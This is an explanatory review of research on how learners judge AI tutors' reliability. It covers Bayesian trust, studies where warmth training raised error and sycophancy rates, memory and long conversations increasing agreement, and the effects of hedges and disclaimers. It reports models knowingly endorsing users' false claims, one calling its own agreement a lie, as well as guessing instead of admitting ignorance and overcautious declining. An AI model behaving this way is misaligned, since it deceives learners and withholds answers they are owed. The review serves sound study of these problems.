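Her 19 right answers out of 20 give an estimate of 20/22, or 0.91, which is sensible for homework. If she also uses it for unsettled science, she trusts the tutor 31 percentage points too much.

She could instead treat homework as weak evidence about research and count each homework answer as a tenth of an observation. She then has 1.9 right answers out of 2, and the formula gives 2.9/4, or 0.725. That is still too high, but the error is less than half as large as before.

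Suppose she has also asked 100 questions about recent research. She could not check the answers, but they all sounded plausible, so she counts them as right. The table shows how this affects her estimate.

| What she counts | Calculation | Expected accuracy on unsettled science | Excess over the true 0.60 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework at full weight | 20/22 | 0.91 | 31 |
| Homework at a tenth | 2.9/4 | 0.725 | 12.5 |
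| Homework at full weight, plus 100 plausible answers | 120/122 | 0.98 | 38 |
| Homework at a tenth, plus 100 plausible answers | 102.9/104 | 0.99 | 39 |

Once she includes the plausible answers, her estimate no longer depends on how carefully she discounted the homework or on how accurate the tutor is. She would reach the same figure if the tutor were right 20% of the time, as long as its false answers sounded as good as its true ones.

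If true and false answers sound equally plausible to a learner, 100 plausible answers should not change her estimate of the tutor's accuracy. If false answers sound slightly less plausible, the 100 answers are weak evidence that the tutor is accurate. Suppose that 95% of true answers and 90% of false ones seem plausible to her. A run of 100 plausible answers then favours an accuracy of 90% over one of 60% by about five to one. Four answers that she had checked and found right would be about equally strong evidence.

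The experiments support some of these steps better than others. The uniform prior is an assumption, and probably too sceptical, because it sets expected accuracy at 50% and people followed an AI adviser much more often than that in the first conversation. People revise their beliefs in the direction the formula predicts, but more slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured this in 240 American adults who used one simulated AI for three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, and changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy by about half as much as Bayesian reasoning required.

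The same experiment is the most direct test of whether trust carries over from one subject to another, and some of it did. People whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with expectations 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict when the same system does all three tasks, since doing well at one is some evidence of general ability.

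At this rate, the student would carry over only 12 to 16 of the 41 points she gained in reaching her estimate of 0.91. Her expectation for unsettled science would rise to between 0.62 and 0.66, close to the true 0.60. The 31-point error therefore depends on assuming full carry-over, which the experiment does not support. Discounting homework to a tenth of its weight would leave her expectation above that range.

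However, mechanics and cosmology may seem more alike to a student than grammar and travel do, so her trust may carry over more easily between them. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people who watched a robot do one task changed their trust in it more for similar tasks than for different ones. But similarity may be a poor guide to what a language model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that when people used some answers to predict others, in school chemistry and logic, their predictions fitted other people better than language models. A human tutor who explains mechanics well has probably studied some cosmology, but the student may be wrong to infer from her AI tutor's good explanations of mechanics that it is also reliable on cosmology.

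In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, feedback also began to correct people's expectations after the first answer in each new task. The student would get no such feedback on cosmology. She might even rely on the tutor more if she lost confidence in her own ability, because participants who were less confident in theirs handed more decisions to the AI when their belief in its accuracy was held constant.

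Counting plausible answers as right has the largest effect of any step in the calculation, but the weakest support. The preference for agreeable advisers suggests that people do something similar, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues give mixed results. If people counted every convincing conversation as a success, their reliance should have risen from one conversation to the next even without feedback. It did not rise in the second experiment. In the third, it rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations with an adviser that was always right, then fell to 38% when the adviser challenged the answer people were surest of. Five conversations in one sitting are too few to show whether a student's confidence would keep growing over a hundred answers she could not check.

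## Whether a tutor's warmth is a reason to believe it

The worry about friendly tutors is that learners trust them more than their reliability warrants. If friendly tutors were more accurate, learners would be right to give them some extra trust. People reason this way about human teachers, with some justification.

### Goodwill in human teachers

People get most of what they know from others. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is often rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, because experts usually know more about their subject than the people who rely on them. Someone who tried to work everything out alone would have cruder and less tested beliefs. The physics student cannot analyse a survey of galaxies, so she does better to believe someone who can.

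A learner who cannot check a claim still needs a reason to take a particular speaker's word for it. Speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless something counts against it. Others require independent grounds, such as the speaker's track record. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) proposes a way in which trust itself can support justified belief and knowledge. This proposal is easier to accept when the trust responds to how reliable the speaker is.

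Goodwill is mainly evidence against lying. A lecturer who cares about her students has a motive not to deceive them, and will probably admit that she doesn't know something instead of bluffing. Her patience also takes time and effort, so it is hard to fake for a whole year. But goodwill is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a devoted teacher's knowledge can be twenty years out of date.

How far it should raise a student's trust depends on how much more common warmth is among honest teachers than among bluffers. Bayes' rule puts it like this:

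new odds of honesty = old odds × (share of honest teachers who are warm ÷ share of bluffers who are warm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, the odds are 3 to 1 that a new lecturer is honest about the limits of his knowledge. If 80% of honest lecturers are warm towards beginners and 40% of bluffers are, a warm manner doubles the odds to 6 to 1. A student's confidence that the lecturer is honest should then rise from 75% to about 86%.

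### Why a tutor's manner is different

There is a simple argument that she should not reason this way about an AI tutor:

1. A company chooses its tutor's manner, through training or through the instructions it gives the model.
2. The company can change the manner without changing what the model knows.
3. If manner and knowledge vary independently, the manner is no evidence of accuracy.

The tutor's warmth therefore gives the student no reason to believe its claims about dark energy. If a company makes all its models equally friendly, accurate and inaccurate ones are equally likely to be warm. The fraction in the formula is then 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Warmth also can't help her tell which of the tutor's answers are right, because the tutor is equally friendly about cosmology and mechanics.

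Friendliness can be deliberate in people as well as in AI tutors. Schools train teachers to be encouraging, and shops tell their staff to smile. A company that takes care over its tutor's manner may also take care over its accuracy, but friendliness sells, so careless companies also have a reason to make their tutors friendly.

Companies may not choose all of a tutor's warmth. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adjust models to produce replies that human raters score highly. People like to hear that they are right, so this process can teach a model to agree with them. A manner that comes from training for approval is worse evidence of honesty than one chosen at random.

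The claim that a tutor's manner is independent of its knowledge may also be wrong, since training a model to sound different may change its answers. If it does, warmth would be some evidence of how accurate a tutor is. But experiments mostly suggest that warmer models are less accurate, so a tutor's kindness would still not be a reason for a student to trust it.

A more hopeful objection is that developers could train good character and honesty together, by giving a model many examples of someone who is kind and still tells people unwelcome truths. Warmth and honesty would then go together in these tutors, as they do in good teachers. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a little support for the idea that warmth need not bring compliance. It compared the patterns inside four models that correspond to warmth and to compliance with harmful requests,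 and found that the two sets of patterns overlapped less after further training. That evidence is exploratory, and giving in to a harmful request is different from agreeing with a student's mistake in physics.

Even if the training works, the student cannot tell from the tone whether her tutor received it, because a model trained only to sound pleasant may write the same friendly sentences. And an honest tutor can still be wrong about dark energy.

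### Five models retrained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether changing a model's manner affects its accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies with more empathy, informal language and validation, telling it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then fine-tuned five existing models, training them further on the rewritten replies. The models were GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, and one model each from the Mistral and Qwen families. Human raters confirmed that the retrained versions came across as warmer.

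The original and warm-trained versions of each model answered questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medicine and disinformation such as conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warm training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

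The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example in which a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together", and said that many people believed he had escaped and that declassified documents supported the idea.

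The researchers also gave each question an extra sentence about the user's mood, their attitude to the model or how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
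| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. The results for sadness and wrong beliefs are worrying for tutoring, because students often get things wrong and feel miserable about it. A student might tell her tutor that she has been stuck all evening, feels stupid and thinks that heavier objects fall faster. The question about dark energy included no wrong belief or sadness, so the smaller figure for plain questions fits it better.

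Press coverage of these results can mislead. In their own summary, the researchers put the increase in errors at 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average was 7.4 and no task averaged more than 9, so the higher range can only describe particular models and conditions. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which is a relative change, not a number of percentage points. A model that drops from 90% to 60% correct loses 30 percentage points, which is a third of its accuracy.

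Relative increases can sound larger than they are. Warm models' error rates rose by an average of 60% relative to the original models' rates on each task, with the largest relative increases on tasks where the original models made few mistakes. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief. If an original model affirmed a hypothetical 25 out of 100 wrong beliefs, its warm version would affirm about 35.

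Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, except the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The models had therefore mostly retained their knowledge, but their answers did not always reflect it.

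In the most important check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So the conversations themselves had done little harm, and the warm style seemed to have caused the warm models' extra errors.

### A dispute about the cause

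Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Training on the original replies, with their tone unchanged, reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm replies, and sometimes more. On common falsehoods, for example, the Llama model lost 9 points either way. Shi and colleagues argue that the models lost accuracy mostly because the training conversations were so unlike the test questions.

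This seems to conflict with the result for cold models, but both results may be right. Ibrahim and colleagues made cold versions only of their three larger models. Shi and colleagues used models about the size of the smallest Llama, the one that had lost general knowledge, and trained them on roughly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more from a lot of unsuitable training.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used training examples that resembled the test tasks. Warm training lowered scores by no more than 4 points on tests of school mathematics and common falsehoods. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, it lowered all three models' scores, by 9 to 23 points. When the tone varied with the task, two models' scores fell by 6 and 8 points and the third's rose by 20. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller drops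 could be due to chance, but the results do not rule out warmth as a cause.

They also tested questions accompanied by an expression of feeling, as from a student who has spent hours on a problem that everyone else called easy. The results differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues. Emotional remarks made the models somewhat more honest and slightly less likely to agree with the user. But the remarks also reduced accuracy in medical reasoning in five of six cases. One model lost about 7 points on school mathematics when the remark came after the question, and 3 when it came before. A distressed student might therefore get a slightly worse answer from some models even if the tutor does not wrongly agree with her.

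The steered models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became more sycophantic, while their scores on knowledge tests barely changed. Steering involves no retraining, so forgetting cannot explain this result. There is therefore better evidence that warmth makes models more agreeable than that it makes them worse at answering plain questions. Warmth would then do more harm to a student with a misconception than to one who asks an open question about cosmology.

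### Whether this applies to current models

GPT-4o and models with 8 billion parameters are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and they do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model had ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who pressed for agreement, praise or biased advice. Another model separately judged whether the tested model was sycophantic and whether it responded properly to what the user had disclosed, such as fear or frustration. A reply that ignored such a disclosure counted as a failure even if all its facts were right.

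Current models are still sycophantic. With ordinary instructions, the models tested failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the conversations that tested for it. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers favored scenarios that another model had failed. Failures were also least common in science and technology.

An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them colder. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to respond properly to feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Warmth and agreement with the user are evidently still connected in these models.

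The experiment does not show how making a frontier model warmer would affect its plain factual accuracy. The average of 7.4 extra errors per hundred questions may be much too high for such a model, but there is no good basis yet for another estimate.

### Long conversations and stored profiles

The student has also been talking with her tutor for two months, which may affect how readily it agrees with her. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as the idea that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. Another model played a user who kept insisting that the assumption was true, with a new argument each time, for up to 25 turns.

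The tested models asserted the false claim within five turns in 25% to 51% of cases, and within 25 turns in 65% to 97%. In a few cases, 8% at most, the model had not given the correct answer in the first place. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the right answer when the model asserted the false claim. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning even described agreeing about the traffic lights as a lie. The models' positions weakened more often with emotional appeals than with other tactics.

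A student with a stubborn misconception could keep coming back to it over several weeks, though few students would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. A tutor that has explained the point correctly four times may give in on the fifth and support her mistake.

In these conversations, pressure increased along with length. In *The Behavioral Ratchet*, Prasad separated the two by filling the conversation history of six models with different material, over 80,433 trials. A history of agreement roughly doubled sycophancy compared with a history of correction. Length itself affected sycophancy only in smaller models, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) puts the cutoff at roughly 20 to 24 billion active parameters. If this holds for tutors, a large model would not become more agreeable just because it had talked with a student for two months, but it might if it had mostly agreed with the student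 during that time.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations in which 38 American students asked a chatbot their usual questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered under several conditions, including no history, a participant's whole chat history, and a short profile that a model had extracted from that history.

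| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with chat history (points) | Change with stored profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

Profiles had the largest effect in three of the five models, but they came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. The newest model, GPT-5.1, did not become significantly more agreeable in either case, so the problem is not inevitable. Two models became more agreeable even when the history was made up of conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

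These questions were about who was right in a quarrel, and physics may be different. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared science questions with moral ones in *Recalling Too Well*. They created conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, ran them through commercial memory systems and then asked a model a related question. On science questions that GPT-5.2 would otherwise have answered correctly, it switched to the user's wrong answer 1.1% of the time when it saw the whole conversation, and between 2.6% and 3.7% of the time with a memory system. On moral questions, it switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and between 18% and 41% of the time with a memory system.

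The memory systems often kept the user's claim but lost the assistant's correction. A tutor's notes might record that a student thinks heavier objects fall faster, but omit the tutor's explanation of why they don't. When the user had accepted the correction, the effect largely disappeared. On science questions that models had first got wrong, a correct user belief stored in memory led them to the right answer about 40% of the time. So these systems made models follow the user's beliefs, whether right or wrong.

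The physics student got her view of dark energy from the tutor. If the tutor stores it as her opinion and later agrees with it, she may take the agreement as confirmation.

### What to do about the manner

Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about whether tutors should be less warm, less human-like or better at combining kindness with accuracy, and each option has a drawback for learners.

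The simplest option is a cooler tutor. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, cold training did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. But a cooler tutor would lose whatever rapport does for learning, such as the help that polite wording seems to give beginners. A student who admits she feels stupid might get a correct paragraph about gravity that ignores her remark, and some students would stop asking questions. Students might come to like a cooler tutor more with time, as people in the British trial did with the cold versions over the month.

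*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give way may also fail to change its answer when it should. A tutor with this problem might not admit a sign error that a student correctly points out. Pulipaka and colleagues found no failures of this kind in any of their tests, even with the strict instruction to put accuracy first, so a tutor can be firm and still accept valid corrections.

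Another approach is to make tutors seem less like people. England's Department for Education updated its safety standards for AI products in schools in January 2026, and its *Generative AI* (2026) has sections on manipulation and on emotional and social development. According to Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI*, the standards tell developers not to "anthropomorphise products" or suggest that they have emotions. China published rules in April 2026 that require such services to disclose that they are not human and forbid them from simulating friends, relatives or romantic partners for minors.

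The English guidance also states that conversational tools for learning should not call themselves "I". Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, question whether this does any good. In a study they discuss, whether a chatbot called itself "I" or "The system" made no difference to how human-like or trustworthy it seemed, though adding a voice did make it seem more human. The participants were adults, and children may respond differently. The rule is mainly meant to prevent unhealthy relationships with chatbots, which is separate from trust in their claims.

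Having a tutor avoid "I" would do learners little harm beyond some awkward sentences, but it probably wouldn't help them much either. Removing its spoken voice might help more, but would make it harder to use for young children and others who find reading hard. It's also uncertain whether seeming human makes a chatbot convincing. Dohnány and colleagues found little direct evidence that it makes people easier to influence, and cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. A tutor that calls itself "the system" may seem just as intelligent as one that says "I".

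Companies could let learners choose the tone, since some students find praise encouraging and others find it tiresome. But struggling students may be the ones who choose the warmest setting, and they are the most likely to bring the tutor wrong beliefs. When Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer through instructions instead of training, the effects were smaller and less consistent, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated a wrong belief. A student who picks "friendly" from a menu would not expect it to affect the accuracy of physics answers, so companies would have to test each setting and tell students if accuracy differed.

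The most attractive option is to keep the warmth and work on accuracy directly. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a third set of instructions telling models to hold their position under pressure and to acknowledge what the user had shared. In four models, this cut sycophancy by roughly half or more without making them colder. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 8.2%. The researchers tuned the instructions to their own test, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

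Shi and colleagues suggest varying tone with the task. Their models learned to be direct about mathematics, firm when a user pressed a false claim and warm when someone needed support. A tutor often has to do all three in one reply, as when a student is upset about a wrong answer that she insists is right. It could tell her that the problem is hard and her frustration makes sense, then say plainly that heavier objects do not fall faster.

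Learners can also reduce the problem without giving up a friendly tutor. The AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* reports that the way users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is. As the title suggests, a student does better to ask which of two objects falls faster than to state that the heavier one does. Asking takes no extra effort, but she has to remember to do it, and students are most tempted to state an answer when they feel sure of it.

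Learners with a warm tutor would hear somewhat more undeserved agreement, because the balanced instruction left 5 to 18 percentage points more sycophancy than the strict accuracy one. They may also be slightly more likely to accept the mistakes that remain, if the small effect of warmth in the trivia experiment is real. For most students, the warmth is probably worth these drawbacks in mechanics, where a textbook will expose many of the errors. It is harder to justify for recent cosmology, where the student has only the tutor's word.

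## How expressions of uncertainty change what learners accept

A tutor's statements about how sure it is might help learners judge its accuracy, even if its tone does not. Developers can add such statements in four ways.

| Signal | Example | What a learner can infer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | A line on the start page that the tutor can make mistakes | The tutor is sometimes wrong | It is the same for every claim and easy to forget |
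| Disclaimer inside a reply | "Remember to double-check this" after every answer | She should check now | It becomes routine, and some claims she cannot check |
| Verbal hedge (a phrase that softens one claim) | "I'm not sure, but dark energy may be weakening" | This claim is shakier than most | The words are vague and may not follow accuracy |
| Number | "I'm 60% confident" | How shaky the claim is | It looks precise even when it has no sound basis |

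Warnings and routine disclaimers can lower a learner's trust in the tutor as a whole, which helps if she trusts it too much on everything. But the physics student may trust her tutor about the right amount on mechanics and far too much on cosmology. To correct that, she needs a signal that changes from claim to claim.

### Warnings and disclaimers in class

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested a standing warning on 252 seventh-grade pupils in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of linear equations for about half an hour over two lessons, with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Three times, some pupils saw a pop-up message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a message that only asked them to read Maddox's guidance carefully.

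Maddox in fact made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all its hints in advance. Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others (p = 0.02). Both groups made about the same number of errors and took about the same time. The researchers could not report on learning, because many pupils missed the final test when classes were cancelled.

Nagashima and colleagues consider whether the warned pupils were thinking harder about the hints or had become less sure of themselves. Either way, a pupil who doubts Maddox and asks it for another hint has not checked anything. The experiment shows that a one-sentence warning can change how pupils use a tutor, but not whether it helps them reject bad guidance, because they never received any. Saarland University's *Fallible AI tutoring* describes a project under way that would be a better test, because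 it varies both a tutor's accuracy and the confidence it expresses. In the Scratch classroom, some children had overtrusted their tutor despite a warning video.

In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave university physics students a standing warning to treat GPT-4o as a fallible peer that could get up to 40% of questions wrong. After a test on forces and motion, some students discussed their wrong answers with the model, while others talked with it about the history of physics. On a second test, the first group scored 73.2% and the history group 62.7%. Students rated 91% of the conversations about their mistakes as helpful, so the warning evidently did not put them off or stop them from learning. It is unknown whether the warning protected them from the model's errors, because no students discussed their mistakes without being warned.

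The model's accuracy also varied widely by type of question, which the 40% figure did not show. When the researchers gave the model the first test, with written descriptions in place of pictures, it correctly answered 68% of the questions that originally had no pictures but only 27% of those that had several. A student who applied the warning equally to every question would have trusted the model slightly too little on questions without pictures and far too much on those with several.

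In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) moved the warning into the tutor's replies. In a database course at a Canadian university, 199 students answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answers with a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to verify them. The tutor often gave bad advice on this question. On average, students lost marks by revising but became more confident in their answers.

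Scores fell by 0.05 marks out of 1 with the disclaimer and by 0.14 without it, but the difference is only suggestive (p = 0.06). If it is real, it is probably because students kept their own answers, since those who saw the disclaimer also made slightly fewer changes. Keeping their answers helps students when the tutor is misleading, but it would lower their scores if the tutor were usually right, which this experiment could not test.

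No student mentioned the disclaimers afterwards, and Bo and colleagues expect that the disclaimers' effect may wear off. After two months, the physics student might have seen a reminder like this 1,500 times. Some of the Canadian students asked for something more specific, such as a percentage for each answer.

### Two tutors that are equally accurate

Suppose two tutors each make 100 claims and are right about 70. The uniform tutor hedges every claim, while the selective tutor hedges 40 and states the other 60 plainly.

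| Claims | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform tutor, 100 hedged | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Selective tutor, 40 hedged | 15 | 25 | 37.5% |
| Selective tutor, 60 plain | 55 | 5 | 92% |

A learner who believes the selective tutor's plain claims and sets aside the hedged ones accepts 55 true claims and 5 false ones. She avoids 25 false claims but misses 15 true ones. With the uniform tutor, she can either believe every claim, including 30 false ones, or believe none and miss 70 true ones. If she has time to look up 40 claims, she will find 25 false ones by checking those the selective tutor hedged. With the uniform tutor, she has to pick 40 at random and can expect to find 12.

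Bayes' rule explains why, as it did for warm lecturers. The selective tutor hedges 25 of its 30 wrong claims (83%) and 15 of its 70 right ones (21%), so a hedge is about four times as likely on a wrong claim as on a right one. The uniform tutor hedges every claim, so a hedge doesn't change the odds that a claim is wrong. If it said "I'm 70% sure" every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the learner would still have no way to tell which of two claims was more likely to be right.

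Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the uniform tutor, a chatbot for science and mathematics learners that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, a real gain given how few errors learners had reported in the earlier study. But the effects on learning were mixed, and the researchers concluded that designers need to make the uncertainty signal more credible and keep learners working when they stop using the chatbot. The mixed effects are roughly consistent with the arithmetic, because a learner who discounts everything also discounts the correct explanations. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may partly explain the results.

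In the same study, shorter replies helped learners notice errors in logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

### Hedges attached at random

A hedge can help even when it carries no information about accuracy. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge. Everyone could also search the internet.

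| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half hedged, as in "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half hedged, as in "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference to agreement and accuracy. It probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people trust it less was an improvement. It probably also helped that people could look for the answer elsewhere. Those who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones.

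A hedge can remind a learner to check a claim, even if the tutor hedges at random. A physics student can act on that reminder when the claim is about pendulums. She cannot check a claim about dark energy, so a hedge on it helps her only if the tutor hedges more often when it is wrong.

The experiment also supports a minor objection to the English guidance that tutors should not call themselves "I". A tutor that follows this guidance would have to use wording like "It's not clear", for which the evidence is weaker. The objection is minor because accuracy did not differ significantly between this wording and the first-person wording.

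### Confidence that readers cannot see

A tutor that expresses doubt selectively needs some internal sign of which claims are doubtful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models had such a sign but that readers were not benefiting from it. A model computes probabilities for the words it might produce next, and the researchers used these to measure its confidence in each answer. They showed people the answers, with the model's ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each was to be right.

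For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time, and the readers' estimates were higher for it about 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, with ties counted as half, the selective tutor's hedges would score 81% and the uniform tutor's 50%.

In another experiment, the models wrote explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To simulate a tutor that hedges when it should, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, readers' confidence was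 closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

However, the answers people gave instead were no more accurate. Most participants knew too little to correct an answer they doubted. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Similarly, a well-placed hedge could keep the physics student from believing something false about dark energy, but she still would not know what is true.

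These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, so the models' scores are out of date. The results for readers are probably less dated, because people still have only the wording to judge by.

### What a phrase is worth

How much people rely on an answer depends on how it expresses uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 people per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little. The gap between the extremes is too large to be chance. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines a further problem, that models and people may attach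 different probabilities to the same words.

People can rely on the same phrase more when it comes from one speaker than from another. In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game in which they saw only the beginning of an AI's reply, not the answer. They could rely on the AI, winning points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up, which earned no points. One AI mixed moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" with very confident ones, and another mixed the same moderate phrases with very unsure ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the AI that usually sounded unsure.

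They apparently judged each phrase against the speaker's habits. This is one way long contact could help a learner. After two months, the physics student may have a fair idea of how reliable her tutor's "I think" is. But she will have learned this from mechanics, where she sees which answers turn out right, and the phrase may be less reliable in cosmology.

People relied on the most hesitant phrases more often in mathematics (14.6% of the time) than in law (7.3%), perhaps because they expect computers to be good at calculation. If students expect the same in physics, they may give too little weight to a tutor's hedges there.

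People are also less willing to use an AI that hedges. In the trivia game, 74% of people were willing to work again with the AI that usually sounded confident and 40% with the one that usually sounded unsure, although they had seen no answers from either. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company whose tutor expresses uncertainty may therefore lose students to one whose tutor always sounds confident.

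Stating confidence as a number avoids some of the vagueness of words. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them on real users. Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numerical probabilities, and that people tend to find words more intuitive. A percentage is also little use if the model has no good basis for it.

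### How well models know their own limits

Earlier models were poor at stating their confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged about 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also cites 2025 work finding that models hedged little because they prioritized helpfulness and decisiveness.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In October and November 2026, it found that leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly.

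How often a model guesses when it does not know the answer greatly affects how reliable its plain answers are. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the remaining 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, and 72% of its answers are right. If the other guesses on 4%, it gives one or two wrong answers, and 97% are right. The real models differ in how much they know, so these figures show only the effect of guessing.

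A model can also achieve a low guessing rate by being too cautious. If it declines a question it would have answered correctly, it looks better on this measure, but the student doesn't get the answer. Declining is also a cruder signal than hedging. Most importantly, the test uses only questions with known answers. A model may be good at declining when it can't recall a date and still be poor at judging whether a disputed result about dark energy will hold up.

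### Training a model to say how sure it is

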